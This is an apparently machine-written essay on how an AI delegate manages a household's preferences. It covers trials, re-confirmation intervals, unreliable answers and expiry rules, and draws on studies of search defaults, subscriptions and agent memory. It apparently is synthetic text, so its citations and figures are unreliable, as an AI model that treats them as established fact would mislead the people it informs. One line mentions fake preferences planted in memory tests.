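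A delegate faces this problem whenever it changes a standing arrangement. Suppose it replaces Ines's usual coffee with another brand and she doesn't complain. Allcott and colleagues estimate from their experiment that 34 percent of people never reconsider their search engine. Suppose the same figure applies to coffee, and the delegate starts with a one-in-three chance that Ines prefers the new brand, or odds of 0.5 to 1. She is certain to keep quiet if she prefers it and has a 34 percent chance of keeping quiet if she doesn't. Her silence should therefore multiply the odds by 1/0.34, or about 2.9, which raises the probability that she prefers the new brand to only about 60 percent.

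A delegate learns little more from six months without a complaint than from one. In the same model, people who pay attention have an 82 percent chance of reconsidering in any two weeks, so about 97 percent of them have done so within a month. After that, most people still drinking a coffee they don't like were never going to bring it up. A delegate that logs each delivery as a fresh acceptance will still become very confident over the six months that the person likes the coffee.

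The 34 percent figure is specific to search engines. People probably notice a bad coffee faster than a mediocre page of search results. They may well be slower to notice a change of courier or home insurer than either, since a delegate can handle these out of sight.

### What a trial costs and what it is worth

Allcott and colleagues also used their model to estimate how different policies would affect users' consumer surplus, the dollar value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

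Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's market share by 39 percentage points and cost the average user about $73 a year. The loss would fall mainly on inattentive people who much prefer Google but would stay on Bing anyway. If Bing were the default for only two weeks and everyone then had to choose a search engine, Google would still lose 15 points, but users would be about as well off as before, with an estimated gain of 6 cents a year.

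This large change in behaviour produces only a small benefit because most of the people who change their minds were close to indifferent. For users of Google's Chrome browser, knowing how good Bing is and choosing freely would be worth 61 cents a year. While Bing is the default, they lose value at a rate of about $84 a year. The model assumes one two-week trial of Bing every six years, when people replace their computers, so the cost averages 54 cents a year. With a two-week trial every year, the cost would be about $3.20, five times the gain. A two-day trial every year would cost 46 cents, which is worth paying only if people learn nearly as much in two days as in two weeks.

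Asking everyone, with no trial, would be worth $5.47 a year on average, out of a possible $5.92. Almost all of this gain goes to Edge users who would rather have Google and have never switched. On these figures, finding people who are stuck with something they already know they don't want is far more valuable than introducing people to something new. A delegate should probably look for those people before it suggests anything new.

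The dollar amounts depend heavily on the model and on a sample that was younger and better educated than American adults in general. Search engines are also free and fairly similar. The difference between a good and a bad dinner arrangement could be worth much more to a household, but a bad trial would also do more harm.

In an example with larger stakes, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Their 2017 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* reaches the same main conclusions.

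About one in 20 of the commuters whom the strike forced off their usual route kept a new one. Among people who had made an identical journey every working morning before the strike, the share travelling differently on 14 February was 5.4 percentage points higher for those forced off their route than for the rest. Other ways of deciding who was affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points, which the researchers consider too low because these methods wrongly count some affected commuters as unaffected.

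Affected commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds per trip, which the researchers value at roughly £380 each over four years. This average includes the roughly 95 percent who gained nothing, so the commuters who switched may have saved several minutes per trip. The strike had added about 4.5 minutes to each trip, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Saving 40 seconds a day would make up that time in 27 working days.

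However, the records end little more than a week after the strike, so the four years are an assumption based on how long people in Britain usually keep a job and a home. The average also combines very uneven outcomes, since about 19 in 20 people lost time and got nothing back.

A commuter's new route is better evidence of preference, though, than a browser setting that someone has left alone, because the commuter chooses a route again each morning and can easily go back to the old one. Commuters also switched more often in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that they had been wrong about their options, much as Google users had been wrong about Bing.

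Tim Willems, one of the researchers, said in the University of Cambridge's summary of the study that if people experiment too little, they may benefit when others sometimes make decisions for them. This is a weak argument for letting a delegate do so, because the strikers had no stake in which route anyone took to work, whereas a delegate picks the alternative itself and its provider may earn money from the result.

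### A trial that ends in a question

A better model for a delegate is the switch-bonus group, whose members knew what they were agreeing to, how long it would last, and that someone would ask them about it afterwards. Ines's delegate could write, "For the next three Thursdays, shall I add ingredients for a half-hour dinner to your groceries instead of suggesting a takeaway? You can stop whenever you like. After the third Thursday, I'll ask which you'd rather have."

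A user might decline a trial. When the researchers only asked Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share stayed around 2 percent, but offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised it to 31 percent during that period. Evidently, many people will try something new for a very small incentive. The experiment did not test unpaid invitations to a trial, so it is hard to know how many people would have accepted one. A delegate can at least make accepting easier by keeping the price close to the usual one and handling the return to the old arrangement itself.

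The length of a trial should depend on how often the person will use what they are trying. Participants in the Bing experiment made about 11 searches a day, so after two weeks they had about 150 searches to judge by. Ines would have only three dinners to judge by after three Thursdays, though a dinner is far more memorable than a search. One dinner would be too few, since her daughter might be ill that night.

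The closing question should name both arrangements without preselecting either. If Ines doesn't answer, the delegate should go back to what it did before and record that she didn't. Otherwise the trial becomes the new default, with the losses that Allcott and colleagues estimated for people who don't pay attention. Her silence shouldn't count in favour of Thai food either, because the Thai Thursdays also began as a guess.

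Announcing the trial also helps with habituation, which the question can't solve. More than half of the surveyed people who chose to keep Bing said they had got used to it, and a household could get used to almost any tolerable dinner. Such a habit could still pass Christman's test, but Ines can only apply the test if she knows that the habit began with a proposal from her delegate, which she would have no reason to suspect after a silent trial.

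### Where a trial does not fit

This design needs an alternative that people can judge quickly and give up without harm, and medical treatments often meet neither condition. A person may feel fine for weeks on a dose that is too low, and stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. A delegate can remind someone to ask a doctor about another treatment, but it should never arrange a two-week trial of one.

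Large purchases are usually too hard to undo for a delegate to make them as a trial. It could usefully arrange a test drive, or a rental in a neighbourhood where someone is thinking of buying, but it can't buy a flat for them to try and then return. Insurance is easier to cancel, but someone who goes three months without making a claim won't learn how the insurer would treat one.

Relationships are also unsuitable, because the other person is affected. If a delegate stopped proposing lunches with one friend for a month to find out whether Ines missed them, the friend might reasonably conclude that she had lost interest, and restoring the calendar entry wouldn't undo that. The delegate can ask Ines whether she would like to see more of someone, and let her decide what to do.

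## Asking again about settled preferences

Suppose Ines tries the three Thursdays of half-hour dinners and tells her delegate that she would rather cook. Her stated preference is better evidence than any number of receipts, but it can go out of date too. By next autumn she may have a longer commute, and the delegate will still be buying ingredients for dinners that nobody has time to make. The obvious remedy is re-confirmation, or asking her again from time to time. But every question takes some of her time and attention, and her answers will be less reliable than a designer might hope.

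### When a new card forces a decision

Payment card replacements provide good evidence that people keep things they would drop if someone asked. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service that was charging the old one. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, treated this as a natural experiment, since a card's expiry date is unrelated to how much its owner enjoys a streaming service.

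They used records from a large American card network between August 2017 and December 2021, and studied ten big services, including sellers of entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. The final sample had about 635,000 subscriptions, all on accounts whose card changed exactly once, 6, 12 or 18 months after signup. A service lost about 2 percent of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8 percent a month in the two months around a card replacement. The researchers could not date each replacement exactly, so the true jump is probably sharper.

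Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card. But they bought groceries and petrol with the new card almost exactly as often as with the old one, so most had not abandoned the account. Einav and colleagues also cite a Danish competition authority study that found subscribers were 70 percent more likely to cancel after a failed payment.

The researchers estimated how often people think about a subscription by fitting a model in which a subscriber's liking for the service drifts from month to month, but the subscriber reconsiders whether to keep it only in some months. The average chance of reconsidering was 0.18 a month, ranging from 0.045 to 0.50 across the ten services. At 0.18, about 30 percent of subscribers would go six months without reconsidering. Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87 percent over what fully attentive subscribers would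 have paid. At the service that gained most, subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 if they had been fully attentive. Requiring people to renew actively every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue from inattention.

The same data could also mean that people think about their subscriptions every month but find cancelling too much trouble. When a card is replaced, the trouble falls instead on those who want to stay. A model based on this effort fits nearly as well, and in it, cancelling subscriptions by default every six months removes 48 percent of the excess. The researchers suspect that inattention matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial. A delegate can address both causes by asking whether the user still wants a subscription and then making any change itself. If it asks Ines whether she still wants a magazine but then sends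 her to the publisher's cancellation page, it addresses only inattention.

The jump from 2 to 8 percent probably overstates what a question alone would do. After a replacement, a subscriber who does nothing loses the service instead of keeping it, and some people who liked the service presumably never got round to entering the new number. Across the whole sample, about a fifth of those who stopped paying for at least two months came back before the 25-month observation period ended. The effect should be smaller for a delegate that asks and changes nothing if it gets no answer. Expiry rules address the separate problem of what to do with a preference that nobody renews.

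In another respect, the study may understate the problem for delegates. A subscription appears on a card statement every month, but an entry like "prefers takeaway on Thursdays" comes with no such reminder. Inattention was also greater among the small group of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive kind of borrowing that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. If designers rely on people to notice stale preferences unprompted, the resulting mistakes may fall mostly on those least able to bear them.

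### How often to ask

A simple model gives a starting point for choosing the interval between questions. Suppose a preference changes at a rate of r times a year, acting on the outdated version costs the person m a year, and each question costs k in time and annoyance. If the delegate asks every T years, the person answers 1/T questions a year, at a cost of k/T. A change can happen at any point between two questions, so the delegate acts on the old preference for half an interval on average before it finds out. With r changes a year, that costs mrT/2. Altogether:

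cost per year ≈ k/T + mrT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at T = √(2k/(rm)).

In one made-up case, a household's preferred supermarket changes once every five years on average, so r is 0.2. Shopping at the wrong one costs 60 euros a year, and answering a question costs 0.50 euros, or about a minute of time at 30 euros an hour. T is then √(1/12), or 0.29 years, so the delegate should ask roughly every 3.5 months. The total cost is about 3.46 euros a year, split equally between answering questions and shopping at the wrong supermarket. The table applies the formula to other made-up cases, keeping the cost of a question at 0.50 euros.

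| Preference | Changes per year (r) | Yearly cost if outdated (m) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seat on flights | 0.05 | €5 | 2 years |
| Brand of crackers | 0.2 | €5 | 1 year |
| Usual supermarket | 0.2 | €60 | 3.5 months |
| How much money to keep out of savings | 0.2 | €600 | 1.1 months |

Each of these intervals looks tolerable for a single preference, but a profile might easily hold 200 entries. If all of them were like the supermarket preference, the delegate would ask nearly 700 questions a year, or almost two a day. Even checking every entry once a year would mean about four questions a week. Few people would put up with that for long, and those who did would probably stop reading the questions properly. So a fixed schedule won't work for the whole profile.

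The yearly cost is not very sensitive to how often the delegate asks. If it asks about the supermarket every seven months instead of every three and a half, the cost rises by a quarter, from 3.46 to 4.33 euros, and the number of questions halves. A designer therefore doesn't need good estimates of r and m. Getting m wrong by a factor of four also raises the cost by only a quarter.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger worry. It treats the burden of a question as constant, but the tenth question of the day is surely more annoying than the first. It assumes that nobody notices an outdated preference between questions, that the harm builds up evenly, and that a second change between two questions is rare enough to ignore. The least realistic assumption seems to be that preferences change independently of each other and at a steady rate. A new job or a new baby can overturn dozens of preferences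 in a week, and the following two years may change hardly any. A delegate on a fixed schedule would ask many pointless questions in the quiet years and could still be months late in asking after a major change.

Finally, the formula assumes that people answer accurately. They often don't, and this changes what a delegate should do with their answers.

### When the new answer is different

At the rate in the supermarket example, about 5.6 percent of preferences change during the 3.5 months between questions. Suppose that people whose preference has changed report the change 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 percent of people whose preference has not changed give a different answer anyway, because they are tired, in a hurry or indifferent. For 1,000 questions, the results would look like this:

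| | Same answer as before | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference has not changed (944) | 850 | 94 |
| Preference has changed (56) | 6 | 50 |

Only 50 of the 144 different answers, about 35 percent, reflect a real change. A delegate that updated the profile after every different answer would correct 50 entries and spoil 94, so it would have done better not to ask again. The spoiled entries might matter less than the corrected ones, since people are probably most inconsistent about things they hardly care about. Still, a designer who adds re-confirmation and trusts every reply could easily make the profile worse.

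The delegate learns more when the answer is the same as before. An unchanged answer lowers the chance that the preference has really changed from 5.6 percent to about 0.7 percent (6 in 856), so the delegate can reasonably wait a good while before asking again.

These figures apply to preferences that were right when the delegate stored them, but an inferred preference may have been wrong from the start. If 30 percent of a delegate's inferences are wrong, a different answer reveals an error about 79 percent of the time, using the same 90 and 10 percent as before. The delegate should therefore readily correct its own guesses when the person contradicts them, and be slower to discard something the person once said outright. It can only do this if the profile records which entries are guesses.

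When someone contradicts a preference they stated earlier, the simplest response is to ask again on another day. If the second reply also differs from the stored preference, the probability that the preference has really changed rises from 35 to about 83 percent, assuming that a second mistake would be independent of the first. Someone who hears the same question five minutes later will tend to repeat what they just said, so the delegate gains almost nothing by asking "Are you sure?" immediately.

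Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built a similar rule into a memory system for language-model agents. The system overwrites a stable preference only after the user has contradicted it in two separate sessions, or three times in one session, and only if the system is fairly confident that each statement is genuine. On synthetic conversations, a memory that favours the user's most recent statement adopted 85.7 percent of genuine changes, but also 41.2 percent of false ones, such as sarcasm and typing errors. CAPTURE adopted 83.5 percent of the genuine changes and 8.9 percent of the false ones. Waiting for repetition therefore seems to miss few extra genuine changes. The rule doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because a simpler system trained on the same labelled examples adopted 82.1 percent of the genuine changes and 12.4 percent of the false ones.

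Many answers that contradict an earlier one apply only in some situations. Ines may want to cook on Thursdays in general but want a takeaway when she works late. If the delegate replaces one preference with the other, it will be wrong on some Thursdays. CAPTURE can attach a condition to an entry instead of replacing it. In tests where a user's wishes depended on context, it did so 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a rival system that normally replaces old entries with new ones. A delegate could also learn the condition by asking, "Is that for every Thursday, or just when you're working late?"

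Recommender researchers faced the problem of unreliable answers long before AI delegates existed. Most early recommenders treated ratings as the truth about a person's tastes, although users were known to contradict themselves. At the 2009 ACM RecSys conference, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues presented *Rate it again*, a method for improving recommendations by asking people to rate items they had already rated. Cleaning up old ratings this way made predictions much more accurate. The researchers concluded that, in some circumstances, a recommender might gain more from a second rating of an old item than from a first rating of a new one.

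*Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application for the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, describes a procedure for comparing a person's two ratings of the same item. If the ratings match, the procedure keeps the rating. If they differ slightly, it keeps the one closer to the middle of the scale, because a mild rating has less influence on later recommendations and so does less damage if it is wrong. If they are far apart, it deletes the rating. It never averages the two into a score that the person did not give.

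A delegate can do the equivalent of giving the milder rating by acting on the preference less firmly for a while. If Ines once said she always wants to cook on Thursdays but now says she'd like a takeaway, the delegate can offer both until it knows more. Safety is an exception. When two answers about an allergy conflict, the delegate should keep the stricter one and ask again promptly.

Because people won't agree to re-rate everything, Amatriain and colleagues also considered which ratings to re-check. Re-checking extreme ratings improved predictions more than re-checking lukewarm ones, even though people are less consistent about items they feel lukewarm about, because extreme ratings have more influence on what the system recommends. A delegate should probably start with entries such as "always" and "never" for the same reason. The researchers suggested testing everyone on a few items and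 then concentrating on the people whose answers varied most. That suits a company cleaning a large dataset, but in a single household it would mean putting the most questions to whoever answers most carelessly, and that person may be the least willing to answer them.

The method treats any difference between two ratings as an error to remove. This is sensible for ratings given a few weeks apart, but if Ines gives a different answer after two years, she may have changed her mind. A delegate that always kept the milder or older view would be slow to accept that change.

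### How the question shapes the answer

The easiest re-confirmation question to write is one like "You prefer Thai food on Thursdays. Is that still right?" It takes a second to answer and lets Ines see what the profile contains, but it also suggests the answer to her. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues found a related effect in recommender systems: people's ratings moved towards whatever prediction the system displayed while they were rating. Those predictions were the system's and not people's own earlier answers, so applying the result to stored preferences is a small extrapolation. The effect might be even stronger when people believe they are looking at something they once said.

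Anchoring of this kind would make replies look more consistent than people's tastes are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that displaying the stored answer cuts the share of unchanged preferences that get a different reply, from 10 percent to 4, but also cuts the share of real changes that people report, from 90 percent to 60. A different answer would then signal a real change 47 percent of the time, up from 35 percent, but the delegate would miss 40 percent of real changes instead of 10. A designer could easily mistake this for the better wording because users would answer faster and contradict themselves less, even though the profile would grow steadily more out of date.

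People may also defend a preference that was never theirs. In experiments published from 2005 onward, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness and later found a similar effect in shoppers tasting jam and tea.

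Ines is arguably in a worse position than those participants, who had made their real choice only moments earlier. If her delegate asks in November why she likes Thai Thursdays, she may say that the food is light and her daughter enjoys it. Both reasons could be true without showing that she ever preferred Thai food to cooking. The delegate might then record her explanation as a stated preference, using her own words to support what began as a guess from four receipts. The effect has limits, since preferring one stranger's face to another's is trivial, and Ines would presumably object if the delegate said she loved a food she can't stand.

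A neutral choice avoids most of this, for example "For Thursdays, should I plan ingredients to cook, a takeaway, or nothing?" It is easy to answer, but it only covers options the delegate has thought of. An open question, such as "How would you like Thursday dinners to work?", could bring out something else, like her husband's wish to cook. But it takes longer to answer, and a language model has to interpret the reply, which may introduce new mistakes. It is therefore better to keep open questions for occasional conversations about a whole area of life and use neutral choices for routine checks.

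People can't correct a stored entry they never see, so the delegate can ask first and show the entry afterwards. If Ines picks cooking, it might reply, "Until now I've had takeaways down for Thursdays, based on some receipts from the spring. Should I change that for good, or only for this week?" She has then answered without seeing the old entry, and she learns where it came from. For an allergy or a medical need, the delegate should show the stored entry from the start, because someone who is still allergic to peanuts may forget to mention them in reply to an open question.

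### Asking after an event or before an action

Since preferences tend to change in clusters, a delegate can avoid many questions by waiting for a sign that something has happened. The card study shows that even an irrelevant event can prompt people to drop what they no longer want. A relevant event should be a better prompt, because more preferences will have changed by the time the delegate asks. If moving house alters 30 percent of a family's habits around food and travel, a different answer in the following weeks reflects a real change about 79 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent on an ordinary day.

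Lack of use may also be a sign that a delegate should ask again. Einav and colleagues suggest that regulators could require active renewal only for subscriptions that have gone unused for some time. A delegate that handles a household's deliveries and bookings may see that nobody has been to the gym since June, or that the vegetables it orders keep appearing on the list of things to throw out.

But many important events, such as the end of Ines's kitchen repairs, leave no trace in anyone's inbox, or leave one that a delegate misreads. A delegate can guard against this by occasionally asking a broad question, such as "Has anything changed at home or at work that I should know about?" One answer could replace dozens of separate checks.

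The other natural time to ask again is just before the delegate acts on a preference. It then asks only about preferences it is about to use, and the person knows the circumstances. But the answer may reflect those circumstances more than any lasting taste. If the delegate asks Ines at seven in the evening, when she is hungry and still at her desk, she will want whatever is quickest, and the delegate should apply her answer only to that evening.

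Delegates that ask before acting usually do so only when they are unsure, and recent research shows that this can work badly once a preference has changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called PAHF, developed largely at Meta. A PAHF agent first searches its notes on the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't clarify it, the agent asks a question and records the reply. After it acts, the user can correct it ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), and the agent revises the relevant note.

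The researchers compared this with an agent that could only ask beforehand, one that could only learn from corrections afterwards, and one with no memory. The agents fetched or put away objects in a home or office for 40 users, and chose between products for 20 shoppers. They first learned each user's tastes through interaction, then took a test without feedback. Next the researchers changed the users' tastes, let the agents interact with them again, and gave a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

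| | Objects, original tastes | Objects, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Questions clearly helped while users kept their original tastes. After those tastes changed, the agent that relied on questions did worse at fetching objects than an agent that remembered nothing. Its notes were out of date but clear, so it no longer saw any ambiguity and rarely asked. In the shopping tasks, it improved after the change, though the success rates alone don't explain why, and it still finished 11 points behind the agent that learned from corrections.

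Liang and colleagues also prove a general version of this. If an agent never receives corrections, and its notes always seem to settle what to do, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks after tastes start to change. If it updates its notes after the first mistake that follows each change, it makes roughly one mistake per change. Questions help in a different way, by filling gaps. One well-chosen question with four equally likely answers cuts the remaining chance of a mistake to about a quarter, and a second cuts it to a sixteenth.

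In the experiments' object tasks, a language model played each user and reliably objected to mistakes. In the shopping tasks, a program identified the exact feature that made a product unsuitable. A real delegate will receive far fewer corrections than PAHF did, and none for the mistakes that people tolerate, as when Ines accepts a decent curry and says nothing. The results therefore don't show that a delegate can skip re-confirmation and wait for complaints. The experiment also did not include an agent that re-confirms, meaning one that sometimes asks about a preference even though its notes look clear. To catch outdated entries, a delegate has to base some of its questions on how long ago the person last confirmed the preference and how much depends on it, regardless of its confidence in the entry.

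An approval prompt is no substitute for asking again, even though it also comes just before an action. Ines's reply to one would be weak evidence of what she wants on Thursdays unless she saw cooking as a real option.

### Letting people label what the system has inferred

A delegate can also collect several entries and ask about them together at a quiet moment. Hossain and colleagues did something similar in a study of 40 people, who each used an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. Everyone used the same assistant, which had no lasting memory and so could not steer people towards its own earlier guesses. After each session, participants reviewed every preference the researchers' software had extracted from the conversation and labelled each one genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect.

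The researchers needed the labels to test memory systems. They replayed the recorded conversations to each system, inserted some fake preferences of the kind an attacker might plant, and compared what the system stored with what participants had said about themselves. Participants later rated pairs of responses without knowing which system had produced them. CAPTURE averaged 4.1 out of 5, and the rival that replaces old entries averaged 3.8. The difference is modest, and the replay made CAPTURE's task easier because the software answered its questions with the participant's own labels, so CAPTURE never had to handle a careless or mistaken reply.

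The four labels may be more useful to a designer than the scores. If a delegate asks Ines whether "likes Thai food on Thursdays" is correct, neither yes nor no is quite right, because she did want Thai food on those Thursdays in the spring. "Temporary" is accurate and takes her no longer to choose. With a label instead of a plain no, the delegate can also work out what to do next. It can delete a temporary preference and add a condition to a context-specific one. If the preference is incorrect, it should have less confidence in anything else it inferred from the same receipts.

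Participants could only label what the software had found, so a review like this does nothing about preferences the delegate has missed. An empty line at the end ("Anything I should know that isn't here?") would help a little. Two or three weeks is too short for many tastes to change, so the study shows that people can sort fresh inferences into four groups, but not how well they would judge entries from a year ago. The participants were also paid and had agreed in advance to check everything. A household that bought a delegate to save time is unlikely to be as thorough, which is a good reason to keep each review to a handful of entries and start with guesses that already affect what the delegate does.

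## Letting inferred preferences expire

A household that checks only a handful of entries at a time will leave most of its profile unchecked for years. Expiry limits the damage those entries can do, because once an inferred preference expires, the delegate can keep it on file but can no longer place an order based on it alone.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session to the next, and finds more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it. One risk it describes is that a stale memory overrides a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

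### What an entry has to record

A note that reads "likes Thai food on Thursdays" can't expire sensibly, because it doesn't show how old the evidence is or whether Ines ever agreed with it. Before the delegate made its first suggestion in September, a fuller entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The household likes Thai takeaways on Thursdays |
| Source | Inferred |
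| Evidence | Four receipts from one restaurant |
| Dates | All receipts from April; never confirmed |
| Scope | Thursday dinners; unknown whether it holds outside that month |
| Confidence | 60 percent in April |

The source could also be "stated" or "confirmed", meaning that the person agreed with an inference when the delegate asked about it. The source affects how an entry should lapse. An inferred preference can lapse without notice. If the delegate quietly dropped something Ines had told it outright, she would reasonably feel ignored, so the delegate should ask about an ageing stated preference instead.

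Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar format in *HabitusMem*. Their system reads a user's history and current request, then writes entries that each contain a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. An entry is active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it.

Deleting a retracted entry can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, a user had asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture. Three of the four possible answers to a later question brought it up again in different words, and the agent used the retracted entry to recognise and reject them. A delegate that deletes the Thai entry but keeps the receipts may also draw the same conclusion from them next month.

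Labeling an entry doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle it correctly, though. In ten constructed tests with retracted preferences, the system recorded every retraction, but one agent answered only one question correctly and the other only two. Both agents answered nine out of ten correctly when a newer preference had replaced the old one. Enforcing expiry in ordinary code would be safer. The code would keep lapsed entries away from the model that picks dinner and use them only to screen new inferences.

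### How confidence fades

A simple decay rule turns the date and the confidence into a time limit:

c(t) = b + (c₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h)

Here c₀ is the delegate's confidence when it last had good evidence, and t is the time since then. The base rate b is the probability the delegate would assign to the preference if it had no evidence about this household. The half-life h is the time it takes the gap between confidence and b to halve. Confidence falls towards b rather than zero because, even when its evidence about Ines is completely stale, the delegate can still estimate her preference as well as it could a stranger's.

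Suppose Ines has just confirmed that the household prefers a certain brand of coffee, so c₀ is 0.95. About 30 percent of similar households prefer it, so b is 0.3. The half-life is 12 months, and the delegate may reorder without asking while its confidence is at least 0.8.

| Months since confirmation | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 12 | 63% |
| 24 | 46% |

Confidence falls to the threshold of 0.8 at t = h × log₂((c₀ − b)/(0.8 − b)) = 12 × log₂(0.65/0.5), or about 4.5 months. After that, the delegate has to ask before ordering that brand again.

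This curve is exact if households drop the preference at one steady rate and take it up at another. With these numbers, a household that likes the brand drops it after about two years on average. A provider with records from many households could estimate these rates instead of guessing the half-life, as long as it left out purchases that its own delegates had suggested.

The threshold matters more than the starting confidence. Raising c₀ from 0.95 to 0.99 delays the question only from 4.5 months to 5.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 delays it to 13 months, and raising it to 0.9 brings it forward to about six weeks. A designer can therefore use one decay rule for the whole profile and set the threshold by how serious a mistake would be, with a low threshold for coffee and a high one for a non-refundable hotel room.

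The Thai entry started at 60 percent, so under this rule the delegate could never have acted alone on it. With the same base rate and half-life, the entry would have fallen to about 52 percent by September.

Whether an inferred preference expires depends on what counts as fresh evidence for it. If every Thai order counted, an entry that had once reached 95 percent would never fall below 94, because the delegate's weekly suggestions would keep leading to orders that renewed it. Only a direct confirmation, or something the household did without prompting from the delegate, should restart the decay.

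### Coffee, holidays and peanuts

A half-life of a year is reasonable for a brand habit but far too long for a holiday. While Ines plans a week in Lisbon, she may look at hotels there every evening. Those searches are strong evidence of what she wants, but only until she gets home. A half-life of a few days would be closer, but an end date would be better, and the delegate can set one because it has her return flight details.

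Not every inferred preference should expire quickly. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in social media histories that each covered 30 days. In 77 percent of them, the user kept returning to the topic. Interest faded in 13 percent and was newly emerging in 8 percent, while about 1 percent were short bursts. A month is too short to tell how long a taste lasts, and some of the repetition may come from feeds that kept showing people the same topics. Still, a short half-life for every preference would discard many interests that people keep.

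Allergies need different treatment because it is dangerous to stop acting on the entry by mistake. Suppose the delegate may order food with peanuts only if the chance of an allergy is below one in 1,000, and one person in 100 has such an allergy. As the entry ages, the estimated chance that the user is allergic falls towards one in 100 but never gets near one in 1,000, so the delegate keeps avoiding peanuts however short the half-life. Some children outgrow allergies, but a doctor should establish that, because a date in a profile can't show it.

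### Dates, events and contradictions

Entries can also expire after a fixed time, such as six months for every inference, instead of decaying gradually. A fixed lifetime is easier for a delegate to explain and for a user to check. It works best when the end is foreseeable, as with the trip to Lisbon. Otherwise it is crude, because an entry based on four receipts lasts as long as one based on forty, and the delegate relies fully on each until the day it expires.

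A delegate could also expire entries after an event in the person's life. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to measure how often events change preferences. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events, 17.5 percent met this threshold.

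Even among preferences that people had picked out as likely to be affected, large shifts were uncommon. Planned experiences are mostly milder than a divorce or a new baby, but some of the shifts may just be inconsistency in how people fill in surveys. A delegate that deleted every related entry after each event would lose far more accurate entries than outdated ones.

Lowering confidence after an event makes more sense. If a new job has a 15 percent chance of ending a particular preference, confidence in that entry drops from 95 percent to about 81. With the other numbers from the coffee example, the delegate would have to ask within about a week instead of after 4.5 months.

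Some changes leave no trace, and Google's list of faults includes missed life changes. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping and travel agents on such changes, including preferences that end with a pregnancy. A delegate can't observe that such a preference has ended, but it could have set an end date for a pregnancy-related preference when it recorded it.

The remaining option is to replace an entry when new evidence contradicts it, ideally after the contradiction has recurred, as in CAPTURE. This needs no time limit and avoids asking about tastes that haven't changed. It fails when the delegate never learns of the contradiction, for example if it never finds out that Ines's husband would rather cook. Contradictions and events can therefore make an entry expire sooner, but a delegate still needs a time limit for outdated entries that neither reveals.

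### When an entry runs out

When an entry lapses, the delegate can wait until it next needs that entry, and then ask, fall back on a generic option, or do nothing. It will never need many of these guesses again. If it instead asked as soon as each entry lapsed, a profile with 200 entries like the coffee brand would produce about 530 questions a year.

Asking suits choices where the person's answer matters and there is time to get one. A generic option is one the delegate would offer a new customer, such as a well-rated, mid-priced coffee, or several cuisines instead of one. It requires no attention from the person, but it pulls households towards whatever is popular, as Matz and colleagues found with agents that knew nothing about the user. Doing nothing suits optional extras. If the delegate stops suggesting Thai food on Thursdays, Ines can still order it herself.

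Doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose the delegate has inferred from pharmacy receipts that Ines's daughter needs a new asthma inhaler every two months. The inference expires while the family is on holiday, nobody answers when the delegate asks about it, and the delegate stops ordering. The family may notice only when the old inhaler is empty.

People often fail to answer even when a great deal depends on it. In 2023, US states resumed regular eligibility checks for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, after a pause during the pandemic. By September 2024, more than 25 million people had lost their coverage. The health research organisation KFF calculated that about 69 percent of them had lost it for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form, rather than because a state had found them ineligible. Some would have been ineligible anyway, but many probably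 lost insurance they were entitled to.

A delegate can avoid much of this by separating the guess from the service that depends on it. When the coffee entry lapses, the delegate loses its authority to choose that brand, but the household still needs coffee. With the inhaler, it should continue the existing order until someone tells it to stop, and repeat the question through another channel or to another adult. When nobody answers, the delegate should risk the mistake that is easier to reverse, such as ordering a spare inhaler that the household can return or keep.

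When someone confirms an entry, the delegate can restore the entry's confidence and lengthen its half-life, since a taste that has already lasted two years is more likely to last another. If the half-life doubled each time, the coffee questions would come after 4.5 months, then 9, then 18.

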